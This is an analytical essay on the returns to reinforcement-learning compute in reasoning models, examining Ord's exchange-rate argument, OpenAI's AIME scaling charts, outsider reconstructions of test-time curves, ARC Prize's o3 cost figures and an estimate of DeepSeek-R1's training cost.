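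Noise is a real possibility with so short a test. An AIME paper has 15 problems and there are two papers a year, so one problem is worth 6.7 points on a single paper and 3.3 on a pair. For a model that gets about half the problems right, a single attempt at each gives a standard error of up to 13 points on 15 problems and 9 points on 30. Averaging 64 attempts per problem, as DeepSeek does, reduces that to under 2 points in both cases. OpenAI did not say how many attempts it used for each dot.

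If OpenAI made only one attempt at each of the 30 problems, the slopes calculated from the first and last dots of each panel would be about 16 ± 6 and 30 ± 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the difference between them would be less than twice its standard error. The actual errors are probably smaller. Single attempts would give errors of 9 points, which would have scattered the dots visibly, but the dots lie fairly close to a straight line, so OpenAI probably averaged many attempts.

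Averaging does not correct for the choice of problems, however. Every point on a chart is presumably based on the same 15 or 30 problems, and a few that suit the model at a particular stage of training can change the shape of the whole curve. Ord notes that the o3 chart uses a different version of AIME from the o1 panels. If one problem in 15 were easy on one version and too hard for the model on the other, that alone would change the score by nearly half of what a tenfold increase in RL compute appears to add.

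## Do the plots show that reinforcement learning gives poor returns?

The best-known conclusion from OpenAI's charts is that RL gives poor returns and will soon be too expensive to scale much further. Ord argued this in October 2025, in the essay that measured their slopes. He estimated that a gain like the one between successive GPT models would take about a million times more RL compute, and predicted that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

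The estimate is based on the o1 charts, where a tenfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. Multiplying RL compute by 10 therefore gives the same gain as multiplying test-time compute by about 3 (√10), and multiplying RL compute by 10,000 gives the same gain as multiplying test-time compute by about 100.

To compare test-time compute with pretraining, Ord relies on a 2021 paper by Jones and on work by Epoch AI. He reports that in both, 1,000 times more test-time compute is roughly equivalent to 100 times more training compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Getting the same gain from longer thinking would take 1,000 times more test-time compute, and getting it from RL would take a million times more RL compute.

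As a formula, if a decade of pretraining is worth *a* decades of test-time compute, and a decade of test-time compute is worth *b* decades of RL, then

RL increase needed for a GPT-sized gain = 100^(a × b)

With a = 1.5 and b = 2, this gives 100³, or 1,000,000. At the same rates, ten times more RL is equivalent to only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times more pretraining.

### How firm are the exchange rates?

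Both rates are in the exponent, so small changes in them change the result a lot. The measured slopes of 16.5 and 30 points per decade give b = 1.8 instead of 2, which lowers the estimate from a million to about 280,000. If *a* were also 1.25, the estimate would be about 35,000. Ord calls his figure an educated guess, and in the online discussion of the essay he put the requirement at 100,000 times current training compute.

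Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always represents the same improvement. The exchange rate between RL and test-time compute avoids this problem because it only compares how much of each produces the same score, so stretching the accuracy axis doesn't change it. In the o1 training panel, going from 33% to 66% takes 100 times more RL. On the line through the test-time panel, the same rise takes about 13 times more compute. Ten times more RL is therefore worth about 3.5 times more test-time compute, which is close to Ord's figure.

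Ord's check against token curves gives the rate only limited support. The gap between o1 and o3 fits the rate, with the reservations about cost and tokens already described. Ord adds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software bugs, which he says is what one would expect if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. But OpenAI has not published that ratio, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rate. If GPT-5 had three times o3's RL compute, the same curves would imply that RL is as effective as test-time compute, and if it had 100 times, they would imply that RL is twice as bad as Ord thinks.

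He also argues that other laboratories cannot be getting much better returns, because their base models and reasoning models are about as good as OpenAI's. That inference also requires knowing how much RL each company used. Grok 4 and o3 score 146.9 and 147.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If xAI used far more RL than OpenAI, as its claim of RL at pretraining scale suggests, the two companies may have had quite different returns despite their models' nearly equal scores.

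The exchange rate between test-time compute and pretraining is even less certain. One commenter asked what it means to compare the two when the better-trained model is also larger. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling rule, 100 times more pretraining compute means about ten times more parameters, so each token takes about ten times as much compute. The exchange rate therefore changes by a factor of ten, and the RL estimate by a factor of 100, depending on whether the comparison holds tokens or FLOP per answer fixed.

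Epoch AI's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough check of Ord's rate. It describes a gain equivalent to ten times more pretraining, and attributes half of that gain to answers 10 to 20 times longer. Half of a tenfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of about three, while Ord's rate predicts a factor of five to seven. These figures agree reasonably well given how wide Epoch's range is, but a range that wide also made the check unlikely to show a disagreement.

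The other half of the Claude gain came with the training and appeared even with extended thinking off. Some of that half also reflects longer answers, because Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor in that mode. Ord attributes a larger share to length. He thinks most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, which were about 30 times longer in his example.

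### What the next tenfold increase costs

The argument about cost needs no exchange rates. It concerns how much a tenfold increase in RL adds to the total training bill, which depends on how large RL already is. Setting pretraining at 100 units gives:

| RL before | RL after | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 times |
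| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

At Ord's rates, every row of the table gives the same improvement, equivalent to about three times more thinking. The compute needed for that improvement rises from almost none in the top row to about eight times the total already used to train the model in the bottom row.

Ord took xAI's launch slide for Grok 4 as a sign that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's cluster with five new data centres the size of that cluster, and using five years of the world's electricity production.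 If only the RL half of an evenly split run grew a millionfold, the whole run would grow about 500,000 times, which is no more practical.

But a developer can consider each tenfold increase in RL separately, rather than a millionfold increase all at once, and on Ord's figures the next one may be worthwhile. Suppose that RL and pretraining each used 100 units of compute, and that the developer will use D units to run the model over its lifetime. Increasing RL tenfold would take another 900 units. Getting the same improvement from answers three times as long would take another 2 × D units. RL therefore takes less compute if D is above 450, which is 2.25 times the original training compute. For the following tenfold increase, the threshold is about four times the training compute used by that point.

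Ord says leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them, though he does not say how much more. A company with a very widely used model could therefore find one or two of the expensive steps worthwhile, even if RL scales as badly as he thinks. That would still fit his prediction, which was that these steps would no longer be cheap.

### Can longer thinking replace RL?

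A commenter objected that Ord had compared RL and test-time compute only over the range where both still help. Extra thinking eventually stops improving a model's score, and RL may raise the level at which that happens. By Ord's estimate, 10,000 times more RL has the same effect as 100 times more thinking. The commenter guessed that Grok 4 had at least 10,000 times more RL than its purely pretrained version, but evidently doubted that the pretrained version would match Grok 4 if it could think 100 times longer.

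Ord agreed that RL lets a model make productive use of much longer chains of thought, and said most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that the developer then has to pay for the longer answers every time someone uses the model. He was partly answering Dan Hendrycks and Josh You, who had disputed his earlier work. Hendrycks had argued that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You had argued that the jump in token use was a one-off, after which further gains would come from RL.

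If this reply is right, the point about cost still holds, but the exchange rate is not a general law. If a pretrained model cannot use 100 times more thinking, no amount of test-time compute will replace its missing RL. Finding out where that happens would require test-time curves for the same model at several stages of RL training. OpenAI's o1 panel shows one such curve, and only the part where accuracy is still rising.

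The two then disagreed about what customers would pay. The commenter expected longer chains of thought to let models do longer and more valuable tasks that people would gladly pay more for. Ord thought paying more would be hard for consumers, many of whom pay about $1 a day for AI. He put the near-term limit for most of them at around $10 a day. At current prices, that allows a tenfold increase in test-time compute, but at his rates a GPT-sized gain requires a thousandfold increase. He accepted that businesses might pay much more for work such as coding.

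The commenter also expected the next three decades of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the previous three. Ord did not accept that, but he conceded that one line of his essay came across more strongly than he had intended. In that line, he wrote that AI developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

Another commenter pointed out that the need for longer thinking may not be permanent. A developer can have a model think for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. Compute used for thinking then improves a later model, and how much compute this saves depends on how well the shorter answers preserve the quality of the longer ones. Ord's rates treat compute used for thinking and compute used for training as separate.

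### Longer answers and the shallow slope

The small amount of information RL gets per FLOP turned out not to explain its poor returns, although Ord had offered it as an explanation. Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give it a single score at the end of an answer thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and wrote that poor scaling fits this inefficiency.

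A commenter whom Ord addressed as Jacob replied that a constant inefficiency cannot change the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same result, then

log(C / 10,000) = log C − 4

and the RL curve would sit four decades to the right of the pretraining curve, just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if RL grows less efficient as training continues. Ord accepted this and said he had been drawing a qualitative connection.

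Growing answer length is one way for RL to become less efficient, and the estimate that it could halve the slope follows in a few lines. Suppose that the average answer at training step s has g × s tokens. If compute per token is constant, a run of S steps uses

C ∝ g × (1 + 2 + … + S) ≈ g × S² / 2

The number of steps is then proportional to the square root of compute. Suppose also that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps:

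R = a + b × log S

where a and b are now the intercept and slope of that line. Since log S is half of log C plus a constant,

R = a′ + (b / 2) × log C

The slope against compute is half the slope against steps. Jacob gave the general rule that if length grows as S^k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

DeepSeek's figures give a slightly smaller effect, because R1-Zero's answers did not start at zero length. By Ord's reading, they grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. For each rollout in a batch, the cumulative total after S steps would then be 500 × S + 0.53 × S² tokens. That total reaches about 380,000 at step 500 and about 38 million, a hundred times as many, at step 8,000. The last hundredfold increase in compute therefore covered a 16-fold increase in steps, instead of the tenfold increase that the formula gives for answers starting at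 zero length, and the slope against compute would be about 60% of the slope against steps.

If o1's answers grew in the same way, its gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute would correspond to about 27 points per tenfold increase in training steps. In the test-time panel, accuracy rises 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. Answer length could therefore explain most of the gap that Ord's first exchange rate depends on. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how quickly o1's answers grew, and the calculation assumes that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of training steps.

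A developer could limit the length of answers during training, as Jacob suggested. Each step would then use less compute, but longer answers also raise accuracy, so the developer might lose some of the improvement from training.

Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's rates imply three times as many. On Jacob's guess, a GPT-sized gain takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. This is 100 to 1,000 times less than Ord's estimate, but still far too much to buy in one step once RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

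Jacob expected the slope of RL to move closer to that of pretraining, partly because developers would improve their training data. While RL compute was cheap, developers found it easier to add compute than to write new training problems, but a model that sees the same problems too often begins to overfit. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on better problems becomes more worthwhile than adding compute.

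### What pretraining cannot teach

An exchange rate between RL and pretraining assumes that each can substitute for the other. One commenter argued that this is often false, because RL can train skills that ordinary text contains few examples of, such as completing a particular kind of task in a particular software environment. In the commenter's hypothetical run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a developer might use 70% of the compute on RL to teach skills that only RL can teach, even if the best split for skills that both methods teach gave RL only 5%. The commenter also expected the supply of natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, which would shift more compute to RL.

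Ord replied that a sensible developer would use several kinds of compute together. On his numbers, a simple calculation favours a 100-fold increase in test-time compute for every tenfold increase in RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute has half the effect of a tenfold increase in test-time compute, so RL would contribute a fifth of the total gain. This calculation covers only how to raise one benchmark score, and doesn't include the value of a skill that the model would lack entirely without RL.

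The benefit of reasoning training also varies considerably between tasks. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did much better on mock AIME problems, but hardly better at guessing where someone took a photograph. Ord's RL slopes come from AIME alone, and mathematics is close to the best case for RL because a program can check the answers. RL might give worse returns on other tasks, or better ones on skills that pretraining barely touches.

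### Progress since the forecast

AI progress has not slowed since October 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Some observers had expected the doubling time of this measure to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training budgets. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. It says the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research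 were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The time horizon estimates for individual models are noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's earlier tests had too few very long tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

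The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar picture. When Ord wrote, GPT-5 Pro led it with 150.3 points. Eight months later, in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. That 12-point gain is somewhat more than the nine or so points expected from Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that those two models topped the index by mid-November. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so comparing scores across that date needs some care.

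These results are evidence against reading Ord as predicting an immediate slowdown. He expected progress to slow, but he said his main claim was narrower, that additional compute would contribute less to AI progress. Progress also depends on how much compute developers add and on everything else they improve. Outsiders can't separate these effects without figures for RL compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier RL, longer thinking and the use of reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another when reasoning models first appeared, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

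AI-assisted research is now another possible cause. METR studied its effect at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research and development probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. If AI systems are finding better training methods, progress can speed up while the return on RL compute under any fixed method stays poor. Outsiders cannot examine the case closely because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

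Developers have also had more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If one of these companies increased its RL compute fourfold a year along with its budget, Ord's rates imply that each year's increase would help about as much as doubling the length of every answer, or using 1.6 times as much pretraining compute. The company could keep scaling RL for some time after the cheap period ended, but rapid progress would then have to come largely from other sources, unless Ord's rates are too pessimistic.

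Models have improved most where developers can easily score RL attempts. This is decent evidence that RL produces gains, but it is little help in estimating the compute behind them. Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Newsroom America describes weaker results where success is hard to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

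A direct test would compare two models trained from the same base with different amounts of RL. Suppose the model with more RL matched the other's accuracy using a tenth of the tokens. Ord's exchange rate would be exactly right if that model had used 100 times as much RL compute. If it had used only ten times as much, RL would be as effective as longer thinking, and his rate would be badly wrong.

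## Can outsiders rebuild the test-time curve by paying for the model's answers?

The test-time curve is easier for outsiders to rebuild than the training curve. Its points presumably come from one finished model thinking for different lengths of time, and anyone can buy answers from a finished model. Outsiders cannot compare successive stages of a model's RL training, because laboratories don't sell the snapshots. Each release gives a customer at most one point on the training curve, with its compute unknown.

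Outsiders can use billed token counts as the horizontal axis of the test-time curve. OpenAI hides the chain of thought but charges for it as output, and it returns the exact number of reasoning tokens with each answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which the customer paid for 2,624 reasoning tokens without seeing them. OpenAI withholds the parameter count needed to convert tokens into FLOP, but this hardly affects the slope of the curve, because FLOP per token is nearly constant for a single model.

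### Zhang's reconstruction with o1-mini

Hugh Zhang rebuilt a test-time curve this way in September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. The full o1 was not yet on sale, so he tested the smaller o1-mini on AIME.

Zhang's first problem was that customers could not set the thinking time. OpenAI had "hard coded" one point on the test-time curve and hidden the details from developers, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that people find easy.) Zhang got around this by asking o1-mini in the prompt to think for a stated number of tokens, then working out from the bill how many it had used.

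o1-mini used about eight times as many tokens as he asked for. This had little effect on the curve, since he could plot the tokens he paid for instead of those he requested. The limited range was a bigger problem, because prompting only got the model up to about 16,000 tokens per problem.

Zhang extended the curve to about 131,000 tokens per problem by buying several answers to each and taking a majority vote. That total is equivalent to eight answers at the longest length that prompting had reached. Accuracy rose to roughly 70% and then flattened. The largest run that still improved the score cost about $50. If that run covered all 30 AIME problems from one year, it used about 3.9 million tokens, at roughly $13 per million.

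Accuracy should flatten as votes are added. Suppose o1-mini gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 20%. With enough votes, the right answer will almost always win. If it gets another problem right only 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, enough votes make failure almost certain. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one. More votes don't change that share, though longer thinking can raise it.

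For the price of a restaurant meal, Zhang's experiment reproduced the general shape of OpenAI's test-time panel, with accuracy rising as tokens multiplied. It did not recover the numbers missing from the panel. Zhang used a different model, and the right-hand end of his curve came from voting, whereas OpenAI's panel shows results from single attempts. The unit on OpenAI's axis is also unknown, so nobody can match 16,000 tokens on Zhang's axis to a particular point on OpenAI's.

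### The labelled curve in the s1 paper

Four months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, published a test-time curve with token counts on its axis. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on just 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Because they ran the model themselves, they could control how long it thought. They shortened its thinking by cutting off the chain of thought and making it answer, and lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop, which prompted it to continue. They called this "budget forcing".

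The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 57% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 7,320 thinking tokens. Because the model's size is public, a reader can convert that point into FLOP, which isn't possible for any point on the o1 panels. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, s1-32B used about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per problem, excluding attention.

The paper also helps explain Zhang's trouble with prompting. Muennighoff and colleagues told their model how many tokens to use, but this did not work reliably. They also found that the gains from budget forcing flattened out, and they tested parallel sampling up to 131,072 tokens, about where Zhang's voting curve stopped rising.

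However, a labelled axis does not show what caused the curve. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1's scaling came largely from cutting answers short. Lower length limits made the model progressively worse, so the curve rises as the limit increases. The gain above the model's normal performance was much smaller. Budget forcing raised s1-32B from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems solved out of 30.

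This is a serious problem for interpreting OpenAI's panel, because the company did not explain how it varied o1's thinking time. If it interrupted the model to produce the left-hand dots, part of the 30-point gain per tenfold increase in compute reflects how much o1 loses when stopped early. The gain from letting it think longer than usual could then be much smaller, and so could the gap between test-time compute and RL that Ord's argument depends on.

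### ARC Prize's figures for o3

A laboratory can also let a third party publish the numbers missing from an axis. OpenAI did this in December 2024, when it invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the samples, tokens and cost for each run. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles and used 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens. OpenAI's own presentation gave prices only relative to o1, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

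The token counts were more informative than the costs. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, first read a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle off ARC Prize's chart. He divided it by o1's price of $60 per million tokens and by 1,024 samples, and got roughly 78,000 tokens per sample. He then noticed the token counts in the table, which give about 55,000. His estimate was about 40% too high, which is quite close given that he read the cost off a chart and assumed o1's price.

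ARC Prize had to borrow a price too, because OpenAI had not yet set one for o3, and its choice changed twice. It began with a rate of about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, which it considered a reasonable proxy, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported. That raised the estimates tenfold. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80. Multiplying the token counts by these prices gives the following costs per puzzle:

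| Puzzles | Samples | Tokens per puzzle | At $60 | At $600 | At $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private | 6 | 335,000 | $20 | $201 | $27 |
| 100 private | 1,024 | 57 million | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 278,000 | $17 | $167 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 24 million | $1,425 | $14,250 | $1,900 |

ARC Prize's current table still lists $167 per puzzle in the third row, so it seems to have missed that row in the last revision. Anyone who relies on the published costs would conclude that six samples cost six times as much on the public puzzles as on the private ones, even though the public runs used fewer tokens.

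The revisions also changed what people concluded about o3. In January 2025, Ord thought that o3 looked better than o1 at a given cost, though he warned in his Forethought essay that no two systems on the chart had run at the same cost. After the March revision raised o3's plotted costs tenfold, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was barely above the o1 trend and that he was less impressed. The December price puts those costs only a third above the original estimate. His first reading now looks closer to the data than his second, although he noted that OpenAI had trained this o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles, which probably helped it.

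Applying o1-pro's price to o3's token count may also count the sampling twice. Interconnects cites a SemiAnalysis report that o1-pro generates several answers and chooses the most common one. Its high price per token may cover those extra answers, but o3's token count already includes every sample. The same problem may apply to o3-pro's price.

ARC Prize said the larger configuration used roughly 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. The token counts differ by a similar factor, 170, on the private puzzles, but by a factor of 86 on the public ones. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the original $6,677 cost of the smaller public run by 172 and got about $1.15 million. Using the public token ratio instead gives about $570,000, half his estimate. It is unclear from the table why the public samples were so much shorter in the larger run.

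In the private runs, accuracy rose by 11.8 points when sampling used 170 times as many tokens, or about five points per tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. That is nearly the same factor as in OpenAI's 64-attempt vote for o1 on AIME, and far below the factor of four in the o1 test-time panel.

Outsiders could not repeat the o3 test. OpenAI chose the two sample sizes, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that did not offer the preview's level of compute, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains. ARC Prize tested the released model at low and medium effort, where it scored 41% and 53%. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 private puzzles, with 82% accuracy. The first answers to come back were for the easier puzzles, so ARC Prize rightly left the result off its leaderboard.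 ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* later reported a score of 60.8% for o3 at high effort, at $0.50 per puzzle.

### Effort levels and hidden reasoning in 2026

A test-time curve is now easier to measure than it was for Zhang, but it is harder to control where its points fall. OpenAI's models accept effort levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A customer can run the same problems at each level and plot accuracy against the reasoning tokens on the bill. This gives each named level a token count, and the customer doesn't have to ask for a given amount of reasoning in the prompt.

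However, customers cannot set in advance how many thinking tokens a model will use. Anthropic used to accept a numerical thinking budget, though its *Extended thinking* warned that Claude might not use all of it, especially above 32,000 tokens. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, reject such a budget with an error, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. They take an effort level instead, which the company calls "soft guidance", and its *Steering thinking* says that the model decides whether to think and how much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens, a range of 2.4 orders of magnitude, but Google says a model might use more or fewer tokens than its budget. For Gemini 3 and later models, the company recommends named levels instead.

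The loss of numerical budgets is only a limited problem, because the bill records what the model actually used, but it leaves fewer points on the curve, and they may bunch together. Customers also can't use budget forcing to fill the gaps, because they can't access the hidden chain of thought. They can cap total output, but an OpenAI model that reaches the cap while still thinking may return no answer, and the customer still pays.

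Fitting a curve to individual answers can mislead when a model adjusts how long it thinks to suit each problem. In ARC Prize's tests of the released o3 and o4-mini, wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones, because the models thought longest about the puzzles that were hardest for them. Plotting those answers would make it look as if thinking lowers accuracy. Averaging over the same problems at each effort level avoids this.

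OpenAI has made its most expensive setting, "pro" mode, easier to measure. In this mode, its current models do extra work on each question, and OpenAI bills all the tokens at the model's standard rate, so a customer can count them without guessing what a special price per token includes. ARC Prize still sometimes has to guess costs when a model is new. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some costs as provisional because they rely on the price of Gemini 3 Pro.

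All these measurements depend on providers counting tokens honestly. *CoIn* (2025) points out that customers pay for tokens they cannot see and cannot verify the total. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could report too many tokens or pad the reasoning with text that does not improve the answer. If a provider overstated every count by the same factor, the curve would move sideways and keep its slope. If it overstated long answers more than short ones, the curve would look flatter than it is. *CoIn* proposes an auditor that checks fingerprints of the hidden tokens. In tests, it detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but providers would have to supply the fingerprints.

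Buying a model's answers lets the buyer choose the benchmark, which even a fully labelled chart from the laboratory does not. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, tested models including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, calendar planning, mazes and other tasks. Anyone repeating Zhang's experiment now would need a harder benchmark than AIME, because the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. Harder problems usually take longer answers, so the new curve would probably cost much more than $50.

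## How close did an outside estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training come?

DeepSeek-R1 allows a check that o1 and Grok 4 do not, because an outsider estimated its training cost before DeepSeek published the real figure. In early 2025, soon after R1's release, Ege Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that turning the base model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported that it cost $294,000.

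Erdil's estimate was off by a factor of 3.4, which is good for an estimate of this kind, but this was partly luck because two larger errors partly offset each other. He assumed about 100 times too many rollouts, which raised his figure, but he also assumed the chips did arithmetic 10 to 20 times faster than they did, which lowered it.

### Counting tokens

Erdil's method starts without any information about chips or training time. It estimates how many tokens the model wrote during RL and multiplies that by the arithmetic per token:

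FLOP = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 37 billion × 8

The 37 billion figure is V3's active parameter count. Erdil took 8,000 steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens from the charts in DeepSeek's first paper on R1. DeepSeek did not report the number of questions or answers per step in that paper, so he borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 answers from the company's earlier work on a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath.

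The 8 is the number of FLOP per active parameter for each token. It matches the simple count of 2 + 6, but Erdil calculated it differently. V3's attention uses less memory but more arithmetic, and with a few thousand tokens of context it takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do. (In Meta's Llama 3 70B, this happens at around 50,000 tokens.) He therefore counted 4 FLOP for generation and 4 for working backwards through the model to update it.

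With these inputs, the model generates 524 million rollouts containing about 2 trillion tokens, and training takes 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of V3's pretraining compute.

To convert FLOP into dollars, Erdil assumed that RL had the same chip utilisation as pretraining, which he had calculated as 23%. DeepSeek's figure for pretraining is 38.94%. Most of the difference arises because Erdil divided by a peak speed of 1,500 trillion FLOP per second, the speed he took for 8-bit arithmetic, while DeepSeek's figure implies a peak of about 990 trillion. At Erdil's utilisation, the RL run would take about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour.

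That was his figure for R1-Zero alone. R1 itself needed a second round of RL, which he thought might cost as much again. But he kept the total at $1 million because he suspected that the batch size he had assumed, which he called the biggest uncertainty in the calculation, was too large. If DeepSeek had used 512 questions per step, all his cost estimates would be double what they should be. He thought his estimate was about as likely to be too low as too high.

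Erdil also tried two cross-checks. DeepSeek charged customers $1.10 per million tokens written by V3, so generating 2 trillion tokens should have cost at most $2.2 million, or about $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. This looked close to $1 million, but the calculation used the same 2 trillion tokens as the main estimate, so it could not reveal a mistake in the batch size.

The other check was on training time. If the model took 8,000 steps and wrote 4,000 tokens in each, it would write 32 million tokens in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, that takes seven to eight days, which seemed practical. Batch size does not affect this calculation because the model writes the answers in a batch in parallel.

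### The disclosed figures

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. It used the same number of chips for roughly 80 hours to train R1, and another 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, of which R1-Zero accounts for 101,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Erdil had also used, this comes to $294,000.

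The step and batch figures give 5.3 million rollouts. Average answer length is harder to determine because DeepSeek shows it as a curve over training. Erdil read the average over the first 8,000 steps as about 4,000 tokens. Ord's reading would make it about 4,750.

Answers then grew even longer when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. If they averaged between 9,000 and 18,000 tokens for the rest of the run, the whole-run average would be about 5,600 to 7,600. A range of 4,000 to 8,000 should cover the true average.

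| | Erdil's estimate | From DeepSeek's disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion | 49 to 98 |
| FLOP for R1-Zero's RL | 6.1 × 10²³ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² | 48 to 97 |
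| Utilisation | 23% | 1.2% to 2.3% | 10 to 20 |
| GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL | 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.8 |
| RL cost as a share of pretraining | 20% | 3.8% | 5 |
| Cost of getting from V3 to R1 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |

The ratios in the last column and the disclosed run's tokens, FLOP and utilisation are calculations from the two sets of figures. The utilisation row uses Erdil's peak speed and his 8 FLOP for both columns. The 3.8% is Khatri and colleagues' 3.75% without the rounding.

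### The batch size

Erdil was right to worry about his estimate of the number of answers per step, but he greatly underestimated how wrong it could be. He gave a factor of two as an example of a plausible error. He had assumed 65,536, and the real number was 512, 128 times smaller.

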